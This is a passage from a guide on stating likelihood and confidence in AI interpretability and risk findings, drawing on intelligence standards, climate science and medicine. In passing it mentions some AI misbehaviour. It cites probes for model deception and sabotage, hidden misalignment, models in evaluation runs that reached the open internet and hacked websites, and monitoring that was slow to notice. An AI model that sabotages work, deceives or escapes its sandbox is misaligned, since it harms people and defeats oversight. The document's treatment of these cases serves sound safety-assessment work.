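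Marchio found no definitive record of why the practice ended. The officials who had pushed for it left in 1977, and a study based on 97 interviews with producers and readers of intelligence found that the percentages had made little impression on users. Some analysts thought a percentage made a hunch look more precise than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote reports for the agency at the time, said percentages did not always work well, and blamed poor training in some cases and inconsistent tracking of how often judgments proved right. The trial lapsed largely because its sponsors left and few readers missed it, so it doesn't show that readers can't use percentages.

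The agency later turned against the idea, telling staff in a January 2015 memorandum that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products".

### Scales with fixed ranges

Three days before that memorandum, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203. Like Kent's chart, the standard ties words to numbers, but it has seven levels. It offers a second set of words for the same ranges, such as "probable" for "likely", and strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets. It also forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

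The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has its own likelihood scale. The table shows its main terms beside those of the US and British intelligence agencies, with the percentages each term stands for.

| ODNI | IPCC | UK Government |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5 | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1 | Remote chance: up to about 5 |
| Very unlikely: 5–20 | Very unlikely: under 10 | Highly unlikely: about 10–20 |
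| Unlikely: 20–45 | Unlikely: under 33 | Unlikely: about 25–35 |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55 | More likely than not: over 50 | Realistic possibility: about 40 to under 50 |
| Likely: 55–80 | Likely: over 66 | Likely: about 55–75 |
| Very likely: 80–95 | Very likely: over 90 | Highly likely: about 80–90 |
| Almost certain: 95–99 | Virtually certain: over 99 | Almost certain: about 95 to under 100 |

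The IPCC's ranges overlap. An event with a probability of 95 per cent is "very likely", but it is also "likely" and "more likely than not", because all three ranges extend to 100 per cent. This can suit a scientist who knows the probability isn't low but doesn't know how high it is. However, a reader who sees "likely" will often assume the scientist would have written "very likely" if she had meant 95 per cent. That assumption would be correct on the ICD 203 scale, because its ranges meet only at their ends.

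The differences matter when a company calls a danger "unlikely", as Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* does in one of its claims about hidden misalignment. The word means 20 to 45 per cent in ICD 203, anything under 33 per cent in the IPCC's table, and about 25 to 35 per cent in the British guidance. Most people would want a company to react very differently to a 2 per cent chance of hidden misalignment than to a 40 per cent chance.

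None of the scales works well for rare events. "Almost no chance" stops at 1 per cent. The IPCC has a term for anything below that, but it covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million. For severe risks, whether a release is acceptable may depend on that difference, so a team with good enough data should give the probability as a number.

Publishing a list of words doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. Dhami (2018) found in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* that analysts expressed uncertainty in a wide variety of language, left out some of the phrases on the official lists, and may have used others in unintended ways.

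### What readers do with the words

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether readers understand the ICD 203 words as intended. In the study, 924 members of the public read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, including one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought its author had in mind. Some participants saw only the words. Others could click a link to the full table, or hover over the word to see its range. The last group saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

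Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by how far the participant's range overlapped with the official one. With *L* for the lower end of a range and *U* for the upper end,

overlap = (smaller *U* − larger *L*) / (larger *U* − smaller *L*)

Suppose someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 per cent, while the official range is 5 to 20 per cent. The two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together span 19 points (1 to 20), so the overlap score is 10/19, or 52.6 per cent. If the ranges don't meet, the score is negative.

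The average overlap was 32 per cent with words alone and 66 per cent with the range in brackets. The link and the pop-up raised it only slightly, to 39 and 40 per cent, mostly because people ignored them. Fewer than half of those with the link clicked it, and those who did usually opened it for only about two of the eight sentences. Even among people who used them at least once, the overlap was only 44 per cent with the link and 49 per cent with the pop-up. A glossary at the back of a system card would probably work no better than either.

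The 66 per cent is an average overlap, not the share of readers who understood the sentence. The formula also gives low scores to readers whose ranges are narrower than the official one. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 10 to 15 per cent is well within the official range but scores only 33 per cent. When the official range was given in brackets, 82 per cent of best estimates fell within it, against 59 per cent with words alone. But anyone who copied the bracketed numbers would have scored 100 per cent on either measure, so some readers must have disregarded the definition printed in front of them.

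The results agree with earlier work by Budescu and colleagues, who asked people to interpret sentences from IPCC climate reports. Readers understood the intended meaning better when the range was in the sentence. The average overlap was 33.6 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent when readers had to follow a link, which they did only about one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues suspect that the overall scores were lower partly because the IPCC's overlapping ranges are confusing.

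Readers whose first language isn't English may have more trouble interpreting likelihood phrases. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets the words from the British scale without their definitions. The median reading of "remote chance" was 30 per cent, three times as high as for "highly unlikely", although the scale puts "remote chance" lower. The median for "realistic possibility" was 60 per cent, although the scale defines it as just under even. Officials who enforce the EU AI Act will often read system cards in a second language too, so companies should avoid both phrases.

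### Scales built from readers' own usage

If readers won't adopt the official meanings, an organization could change the meanings to suit its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, as part of the NATO research group SAS-114. Their better method measured how well people thought each number fitted a phrase, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. They averaged the results into a curve for each phrase and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where the two curves crossed.

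Researchers used American readers' interpretations of IPCC sentences to set new ranges of 0 to 15 per cent for "very unlikely", 15 to 40 for "unlikely", 40 to 75 for "likely" and 75 to 100 for "very likely". When they tested these ranges in other countries, British readers' best estimates fell within the new ranges 50 per cent of the time and within the IPCC's ranges 27 per cent of the time. The figures for Australian readers were 45 and 25 per cent. In a second study, the researchers built a scale from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British analysts. The British analysts' interpretations matched the new scale 79 per cent of the time, a US scale 53 per cent, and the British scale in use at the time 56 per cent.

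The improvement is partly automatic, since readers' interpretations are more likely to fall within a wider range. The IPCC's "very likely" covers 10 percentage points, while the readers' version covers 25. Under the readers' scale, a scientist could also call something "likely" when it had a 40 per cent chance, and so would probably not happen. Wintle and colleagues add that average readings drift towards the middle for words at the ends of a scale, so a scale based on them is poorly suited to describing rare events. A laboratory that adopted such a scale would gain agreement but lose some precision that its leaders may need.

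It seems better to keep the ICD 203 ranges and print them in the text. Some of them match ordinary usage reasonably well. When Wintle and colleagues asked people what the words meant outside any sentence, the answers for "roughly even chance" matched its range almost perfectly, while those for "likely" and "unlikely" fitted less well. On average, people put "likely" at 75 per cent, near the top of its range, so a writer who means 60 per cent has particular reason to give the numbers.

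### Same number, opposite advice

Suppose a team estimates a 20 per cent chance that a model will sabotage its work. The team could write that sabotage is "unlikely" or that there is "a small chance" of it. Both phrases fairly describe 20 per cent, but "unlikely" sounds like a reason to go ahead and "a small chance" like a reason to wait. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its *directionality*. "Unlikely" draws attention to the reasons the event might not happen, whereas "a small chance" draws attention to the event and the reasons it might.

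Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided whether to endorse a medical treatment. Almost three times as many endorsed it when told there was "some possibility" it would help as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

The wording of a safety report can influence a decision even if the writer doesn't intend it to and writes nothing false. A team that wants the release to go ahead will naturally write "unlikely", while a worried team will write "we can't exclude a chance". Official scales contain both kinds of phrase. ICD 203, for example, lists "roughly even chance" directly after "unlikely".

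People disagree more about what negative phrases mean than about positive ones. In Wintle and colleagues' main experiment, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Safety reports are full of negative phrases because they are mostly about things their writers hope won't happen.

The simplest remedy is to give both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't. Kent told readers of his chart that something an analyst called unlikely still had about a one in four chance of happening. A report could likewise say that sabotage is "unlikely (20–45 per cent)" and add that this means at least a one in five chance.

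### The dispute between numbers and words

Many researchers who study the question would go further and state likelihood mainly in numbers. Friedman's *War and Chance* draws on a database of nearly a million forecasts to argue that foreign policy analysts should assess uncertainty explicitly. Intelligence agencies have mostly chosen words. According to *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021), virtually all the agencies that adopted policies on expressing probability after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons chose a list of phrases tied to numerical ranges.

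One advantage of numbers is that readers can combine them, which matters because findings about models often reach leaders through several uncertain steps. Suppose a monitor will protect the next model only if a finding holds on the current release and then survives another round of training. If each step is "likely", a reader may conclude that the monitor is likely to work. But if the first step has a 70 per cent chance of success, and the second has a 70 per cent chance once the first has succeeded, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. Using the full ICD 203 range for "likely", it could be anywhere from 30 to 64 per cent. Dhami and colleagues report that people find it hard to combine verbal probabilities, and that analysts resort to guesswork.

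The UK Government uses words to express likelihood because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, so numbers would look too precise. But vague words can also make a judgment seem more certain than it is. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes climate scientists whose forecasts were so imprecise that people could read more confidence into them than the scientists intended.

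Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether false precision makes decision-makers reckless. They asked 407 national security officials, mostly military officers, and a larger sample of the public to judge proposals such as a mission to rescue hostages. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, and others read that there was a 65 per cent chance they were there.

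Numbers made one group of 199 officials less willing to act, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created an illusion of rigour. Average support for the rescue was 5.33 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other group of officials, who judged three different scenarios, showed almost no overall difference in support. Among the public, numbers reduced support by an average of 0.45 points.

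Giving people numbers didn't make them rash, and sometimes made them more cautious. This may be partly because many readers take "likely" to mean more than 65 per cent; the average in Wintle and colleagues' study was about 75 per cent. Friedman and colleagues accept that more caution isn't always better, because acting on incomplete information is sometimes the right decision.

Their second experiment supports the case for words. Participants estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. Friedman and colleagues had suggested a possible reason in advance, which is that someone who is fairly sure but has a small doubt may start at 100 per cent and come down only to 95. If she has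 to choose a phrase, she may settle for "very likely", whose range starts at 80 per cent. They think training might correct the problem. Until it does, letting an interpretability team choose any number could make its judgments worse, even though they would be clearer.

Several numbers at once can also confuse a reader. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, President Obama heard a wide range of probabilities that bin Laden was there, some as low as 30 or 40 per cent. He reportedly complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and he settled on about fifty-fifty (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*). Using words instead would hardly have helped, since they could have hidden the disagreement, as "serious possibility" hid it from Kent's board. Lab staff should discuss such differences before the briefing,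 then give the leader one range and explain what they disagree about.

People learn words for likelihood early and prefer to use them, and some readers struggle with percentages. In Wintle and colleagues' study, people who were better with numbers understood the scale better. But resistance to numbers can fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose head, Alan Barnes, had analysts write judgments such as "very unlikely (1/10)" from 2004 to 2011. Staff worried at first that readers would think someone had calculated the figures scientifically. Barnes reported that staff got used to the numbers, which drew more attention to the judgments they were making. His account is encouraging, but it isn't independent because he had promoted the system himself.

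Dhami and colleagues compared words for likelihood with lines that grew darker or thicker as probability rose, but they didn't test numbers. Neither kind of line did better than words overall, and the Dutch participants read thickness less reliably than words.

On balance, the evidence favours showing readers numbers. It also gives some reason to make writers choose from a short scale, which may restrain their overconfidence. Ho and colleagues recommend combining words and numbers where the evidence doesn't justify numbers alone. A phrase from a short scale, followed by its fixed numerical range, gives readers numbers and limits writers' choices, although nobody seems to have tested this on interpretability findings.

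### A rule for likelihood statements

A briefing writer could follow these steps:

1. Write a statement that a particular test could show to be false, naming the model, the prompts and the size of the effect.
2. Choose one term from the first column of the table of scales above, using the ICD 203 ranges.
3. Print the range in brackets after the term every time it appears.
4. Add the chance of the opposite outcome if the reader might act on it.
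5. Use a narrower range or a single number only if data support it, and give well-measured rare risks as "about 1 in 1,000".
6. If the team can't choose a term, write "possible" without an adjective and say what evidence is missing.

The second step is easier if the team starts from its own record. If 20 of its earlier interventions worked on the original prompts and 13 of those also worked on new ones, 65 per cent is a sensible starting point for the next intervention of the same kind. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish 65 per cent from 60 or 70, so the team should write "likely (55–80 per cent)" rather than "65 per cent". If the new intervention differs from the earlier ones, the team can choose another term and explain why.

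For the deception feature, the result might read: "Suppressing this feature in the released model is likely (55–80 per cent) to lower the rate of deceptive answers on new prompts by at least a quarter. There is a 20 to 45 per cent chance that it will not."

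## Stating confidence separately from likelihood

Two estimates can give the same likelihood but warrant very different levels of confidence. In an invented example, a laboratory has one probe that detects deception and another that detects sabotage, and its leader wants to know whether each will still work on the next release. Engineers retrain copies of the current model and test the probes on them. The deception probe works on 120 of 200 copies. The engineers have time to test the sabotage probe on only five, and it works on three. If the next release resembles the copies, each probe has about a 60 per cent chance of working on it.

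Five more tests of each probe could affect these estimates very differently:

| | Now | If it fails all five | If it passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 205 (59%) | 125 of 205 (61%) |
| Sabotage probe | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The two probes offer the same odds if the leader has to choose tonight, but she should treat them differently if she can wait a day for five more tests. Suppose she will install a probe only if it has at least an even chance of working. The tests can't lower her estimate for the deception probe below 50 per cent, so she may as well install it now. They could lower her estimate for the sabotage probe well below 50 per cent, so she has a good reason to wait.

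A single number can't express both how likely a probe is to work and how much evidence supports that estimate. An engineer worried about thin evidence might lower the sabotage probe's estimate to 45 per cent. The leader would then reject the probe, although it passed most of its tests and its estimate might reach 80 per cent after a few more. She also couldn't distinguish it from a probe that had worked on 90 of 200 copies and does fail more often than not.

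Confidence also depends on how closely the tests match the situation being predicted. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 53 to 67 per cent for the deception probe's result and 23 to 88 per cent for the sabotage probe's, but these intervals account only for sampling error. If the engineers retrained the 200 copies only lightly but the next release will go through months of new training, they should have less confidence in the 60 per cent figure, however narrow its interval.

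### The American rule

US intelligence analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. ODNI gives the reason in ICD 203 as avoiding confusion, and it is easy to see how the confusion arises. "We have low confidence that the probe is likely to work" might mean that the team has thin evidence for an optimistic estimate, but in everyday English, having low confidence that something will work means expecting it to fail. Two sentences avoid this:

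> The sabotage probe is likely (55–80 per cent) to work on the next release. We have low confidence in this judgment because we tested the probe on only five retrained copies.

According to the directive, confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. Analysts should also name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and explain how much the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should say what new evidence would make them more or less certain. For the sabotage probe, the main assumption is that the next release will resemble the retrained copies, and the obvious way to get new evidence is to test the probe on a nearly finished version of that release.

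ODNI has amended the directive more than once since 2015, without changing this rule. One amendment mainly concerns the ombuds, an official who hears complaints about analysis. Its printed date of January 2022 must be wrong, because it cites a memorandum from August 2022. A later amendment requires analysts to receive annual training in the standards. The government web page *IC Analytic Standards* gives June 2023 as the date of the latest approval, and ICD 203 was still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026.

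### How the rule fared

A National Intelligence University paper gives an unusually frank account of the rule's history. It covers information up to April 2019, and ODNI (2024) released it with some deletions under the Freedom of Information Act.

In the 1950s, intelligence analysts used "confidence" mostly for margins of error in numbers such as Soviet production figures. By the early 2000s they were attaching confidence levels to broader judgments without defining them, including in the flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress ordered checks on whether intelligence products properly expressed "uncertainties or confidence". The 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their confidence and explain it.

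But that version didn't define the levels, and the current text doesn't either. Most agencies settled on "high", "moderate" and "low" but applied different criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Two agencies with the same evidence could therefore report different levels, one "high" and the other "moderate". Two AI laboratories would have the same problem if one based its ratings on a probe's accuracy and the other on whether a second method gave the same result.

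Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow statements combining likelihood and confidence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the writers of the President's daily briefing to put the two in separate statements, and ODNI extended the practice to all analysts in 2015. But the confusion continued. Agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence levels in December 2018, and "moderate" appeared to have become the default for most products.

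Analysts have understandable reasons to default to a middle rating. An analyst who writes "high" looks foolish if the judgment proves wrong, and one who writes "low" may be asked why she is reporting it at all. But if nearly every judgment gets the same rating, readers learn almost nothing from it.

The paper sets out four options for the intelligence agencies:

1. Reinforce the levels, by keeping them and writing clear shared definitions.
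2. Refine them, by rebuilding the concept so that the levels track real differences in certainty.
3. Replace them with some other way of expressing uncertainty.
4. Do nothing.

It doesn't choose between these options, but it suggests that the concept itself may be the problem, in which case better guidance alone wouldn't fix it. If the agencies reinforce the levels, it recommends starting with a trial that they could abandon if it failed. A laboratory has an easier task because it has no habits to undo. It can tie each level to checks that a team either ran or didn't, try the levels on a few real readers, and see whether most findings are rated "moderate".

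The paper also warns that the two ratings are "separate but not separable", and illustrates this with two forecasts about imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia. But according to the paper, it would be nonsense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, because thin evidence can't support near-certainty.

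This is a useful check for interpretability teams, who often have a short run of perfect results. If an intervention has worked three times out of three, the raw rate is 100 per cent. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for small samples, gives a more sensible estimate:

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2) = 4/5, or 80 per cent

A team whose only evidence is those three tests shouldn't write "almost certain". If it has another reason to be nearly sure, such as a long record with very similar interventions, that record is good evidence and the confidence rating should reflect it.

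### Whether readers can tell the two apart

Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences helps only if readers know how to use the sentence about confidence. In principle, a reader who learns that a "likely" judgment has low confidence should allow for a wider range of probabilities around it, rather than decide that the event is less likely.

Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested whether people interpret the two this way, in experiments that included one with 275 participants and another with 796. Printing the numerical range in the text helped participants understand the likelihood phrases, as Wintle and colleagues had found, but it didn't help them understand confidence. They failed to connect the confidence level with how precise their own estimates should be. So a briefing that follows the American rule perfectly may still leave its readers unsure what "moderate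 confidence" means.

Specialists seem to do better. Kause and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts who had written for the IPCC, the UN climate panel. The experts gave wider probability ranges when a likelihood term came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", though their answers only partly matched the panel's guidance. The experts had worked with this vocabulary for years. A head of research who reads confidence ratings every week might learn it too, but a legislator's aide who sees one system card a year probably won't.

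### How far an estimate could move

An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, makes a broader argument for reforming the American standards. It objects that usefulness to the decision-maker comes only fifth among the nine standards for good analysis. The same objection applies to confidence levels, since a leader who hears "low confidence" still doesn't know whether to wait, commission more tests or go ahead.

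In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser propose dividing confidence into three questions: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about the estimate, and how much new information could change it.

The last of these matters most to someone deciding whether to wait. The sabotage probe's estimate could move from 60 per cent to 30 or 80 within a day. Suppose instead that a tool for describing activations suggests a model has a hidden motive, and the team has no other method that could confirm it. Confidence is again low because the evidence is thin, but another week of work would probably not change the estimate. The leader would do better to decide now, perhaps by restricting what the model can do. Reporting only "low confidence" would not distinguish the two cases.

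Disagreement can also matter on its own. If two teams read the same results and one puts a monitor's chance of working at 40 per cent while the other puts it at 75, they may disagree about what the results mean, and more data may not settle that. The leader should then hear both teams' reasons before paying for more tests.

There is some evidence that people can use these distinctions. In one experiment, each of the three aspects separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In another, inexperienced forecasters distinguished between them. These results are more encouraging than Duke's, perhaps because "five more tests could move this to 30 or 80 per cent" is easier to understand than what follows from "low", although the two studies asked people to do different things.

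To say how far an estimate could move, a writer can imagine the best and worst results of the next planned experiment and write down what the team would believe after each. This doesn't require a formula. If the two estimates are nearly the same, the experiment isn't worth delaying a decision for.

### Designs from climate science, medicine and British intelligence

The IPCC bases its confidence in a finding on two ratings. It rates the evidence for the finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high".

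For an interpretability finding, the grid would show whether the team lacks evidence or agreement. Suppose results from a verbalizer and a probe both suggest that a model recognizes a test, but nobody has run an intervention. Agreement is high and evidence is limited, so the team needs another experiment. Now suppose several groups have each run careful experiments on where a model stores a fact and reached different answers. The evidence is fairly robust but agreement is low, so the groups need to work out why their results differ. Both findings might be rated "medium confidence", and a reader who saw only that rating couldn't tell which problem applied.

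The experts in Kause and colleagues' survey based their confidence more on the evidence side of the grid than on the agreement side. The physical scientists among them knew the guidance better and followed it more often than the others did. A laboratory would probably see a similar split between the interpretability team that wrote the guidance and everyone else who has to use it.

IPCC authors also generally use likelihood terms only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence, unless they say otherwise. This prevents odd combinations of likelihood and confidence, but it would work badly for AI laboratories. Few interpretability findings deserve high confidence yet, so leaders would get no estimate for most of the questions they have to decide. A rough estimate with a clear caveat is usually better than none. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology,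 warns that expert knowledge can do harm if it is expressed so hesitantly that other people's overstated claims displace it.

Medicine has the most developed system, GRADE, which panels that write treatment guidelines use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies at "low". The panel then lowers the rating if the studies are poorly run, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if researchers probably left unfavourable results unpublished. It can also raise the rating, for example if the effect is very large.

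Several of these resemble the checks described earlier. For instance, a test on an early version of a model is indirect evidence about the released one. Unpublished failures are another concern. If an interpretability team trains twenty probes for deception and reports only the best one, that probe's accuracy will look better than it should, even if the team ran every check on it, so leaders should also hear about the other nineteen.

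Early versions of GRADE described the levels of certainty much as Friedman and Zeckhauser would. Certainty was high if further research was very unlikely to change the panel's confidence in the estimate, and low if it was very likely to have an important effect on that confidence. Later versions describe how close the true effect probably is to the estimate. The older wording is more useful for a leader deciding whether to wait for more research.

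GRADE also rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient will otherwise die. Similarly, a laboratory leader can restrict a model because of a low-confidence finding if the possible harm is grave and the restriction has few drawbacks. The finding remains low-confidence, and the leader is responsible for the decision to be cautious.

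British intelligence analysts rate their analytical confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from the likelihood scale. American analysts use the same three words, so the British rating probably also needs a stated reason and some indication of what would change it.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's recent risk ratings show that when one scale expresses both likelihood and confidence, a rating can stay the same even though the assessed risk has risen. Anthropic (2025) concluded in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 used almost the same words. In April 2026, Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low", but added that it was higher than before.

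The Fable 5.1 system card explains that Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating to "low" in August because the cybersecurity incidents had left it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still justified a lower rating. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had left the rating unchanged even though the risk was higher than before.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi explains why three incidents in which models hacked real websites were worrying. The models had unintended open internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Part of Anthropic's case for low risk is that its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour, so the late discovery weakened the evidence for the rating even if the models were no more dangerous than anyone had thought.

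The August report contains another change from "very low" to "low", for a different reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic found that it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors talk to its models, and corrected February's rating. Anthropic thought this gap in its safeguards was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that other gaps like it had become more likely. A reader who compares only the ratings could not tell this change, prompted by a known gap, from the earlier one, prompted by doubt about the evidence.

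She also can't look up what the ratings mean. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each risk report to include an overall risk assessment but doesn't set a scale for it. In thezvi's view, no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", so the choice is partly a matter of feel. Friedman and colleagues note that the US Department of Homeland Security also sorted terrorist threats into "elevated", "intermediate" and "imminent" without giving clear probabilities for any of them.

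In covering the change, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* correctly reported that Anthropic had cited the cybersecurity incidents, but the headline gives the impression that the company had found more danger. The same report described faster progress in automated research, which may partly explain the word "rising". Few people who saw only the headline would have guessed that Anthropic thought its arguments still supported the old rating.

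Anthropic states confidence separately in places. Writing about Model 2, an unreleased model, it said it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Axios quoted that passage, and its meaning is clear. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic also explained what weakened its evidence and how much that mattered. It wrote that its alignment assessment, which includes the analyses of model internals, gave somewhat weaker evidence for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5 because staff had used the newer model for less time. It added that this didn't significantly change its confidence in the claims that depend on the assessment, since other arguments also support them.

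Outside reviewers can make the same distinction. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Someone could agree with this criticism of the argument and still believe that the risk was very low.

### The case for one cautious rating

There is a good argument that Anthropic was right to raise the rating. If the arguments for a low risk might be wrong, the overall risk has to include what would happen in that case:

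P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm | sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm | flawed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent if the arguments are sound and 3 per cent if they are flawed, and that there is a 10 per cent chance they are flawed. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.39 per cent, nearly four times the risk if the arguments are sound. Incidents that make a flaw more likely therefore raise the overall risk, even if nobody has found a new danger.

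thezvi reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, and would choose "low" because of uncertainty about the models even after accepting all of Anthropic's main claims. thezvi also points out that Anthropic rated one component of the risk, misalignment that someone deliberately engineers, as "low". The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so "very low" was hard to defend anyway. thezvi's own inclination was towards "medium".

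A single rating also has practical advantages. A leader who needs to know which safeguards apply can act on it directly. Duke's participants struggled to use a separate confidence level, and a busy reader may remember "very low" and forget the sentence that qualifies it. A laboratory that must publish only one rating should choose one that allows for the chance that its own arguments are wrong.

Safety margins compound when several people add them in turn. An interpretability finding may go into an alignment assessment, then a claim in a risk report, and then an overall rating. If three authors each double the estimated risk to be safe, and none says so, a 0.1 per cent risk reaches the leader as 0.8 per cent. Dhami warns of such compound errors when intelligence agencies build on one another's reports. The leader may also add her own margin, or discount the figure because she suspects that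 everyone has padded it.

Caution is easier to follow when it appears in the decision, because readers can see both the uncertain judgment and the cautious response to it. For example, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it applies the safeguards for a model that could.

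For misalignment, a laboratory could publish a cautious estimate and still keep confidence separate. With the invented numbers above, the statements might read:

> We estimate a 0.4 per cent risk that misalignment in our current models will cause a catastrophe in the next year. Our arguments alone would support 0.1 per cent, but we raised the estimate to allow for the chance that they are wrong. We have low confidence in the 0.4 per cent estimate because we were slow to notice that models in cybersecurity tests had reached the open internet. Our review of the remaining test records could lower it towards 0.1 per cent or raise it towards 3 per cent.

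A regulator reading this would know to ask when the review will finish. If she remembers only the first sentence, she will still know the cautious figure.

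## Writing the label, with a worked case

When a long interpretability analysis becomes a sentence in an executive summary and then a headline, it usually loses the method, the model version and the doubts. A label is a short standard statement of those details that stays attached to the finding. The label proposed here has eight fields. No laboratory uses it yet, but most of its content comes from rules that US intelligence analysts already follow.

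### Nine standards for analysts

ICD 203 contains nine "tradecraft standards" for written analysis, and ODNI requires every intelligence agency to review its reports against them. The table summarizes each standard and shows which part of the label applies it to an interpretability finding.

| Standard | What analysts must do | Field of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources and methods | Describe the quality of the sources, data and methods | Type of result; model and conditions |
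| 2. Uncertainty | State and explain likelihood and confidence | Likelihood; confidence |
| 3. Information and judgment | Separate the underlying information from assumptions and conclusions | Finding; not shown |
| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | Best rival explanation |
| 5. Relevance | Address what the analysis means for the reader | None (left to the briefing) |
| 6. Argument | Put a clear main message first and acknowledge contrary evidence | Finding |
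| 7. Change | Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones | None (left to the record of past findings) |
| 8. Accuracy | Make judgments precise enough to check | Likelihood |
| 9. Visual information | Use a picture where it conveys something better than text | None |

Under the second, third and fourth standards, analysts should name developments that would change their conclusions, so the label has a separate field for them. A label rarely needs a picture, although a curve can help when an effect rises and then falls as steering gets stronger.

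The third standard applies especially well to named features. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. The fact that a feature was active is information, but the claim that its name describes it correctly is an assumption. "The model was being deceptive" is a judgment that depends on that assumption. When an analyst's whole argument depends on an assumption, the analyst must state it explicitly and explain what follows if it is wrong.

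### The eight fields

The writer first states the *type of result* (association, effect of an intervention, or counterfactual) and names the method. Someone who reads only this line will know whether the researchers changed anything inside the model or only observed it.

The *finding* is one sentence that uses only the verbs the method supports, which are listed in the earlier verb table. People will quote it without the rest of the label, so it has to be true by itself. It should therefore name the model version, even though another field also gives it.

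The *Not shown* field states the wrong conclusion that readers are most likely to draw. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. Anthropic reports that a feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this. Many readers would conclude that the model thought it was doing wrong, and Anthropic comes close to saying so in its own discussion. The field should address that conclusion directly: "Not shown: that the model regarded emptying the files as wrong." A general warning about the limits of interpretability would not correct this mistake. A writer who can't guess what readers will get wrong can show the finding to a colleague from another department and ask why the model acted as it did.

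*Model and conditions* gives the model version, the kind of prompts and the number of cases, so that the reader notices when a result comes from an early version but the decision concerns the released one.

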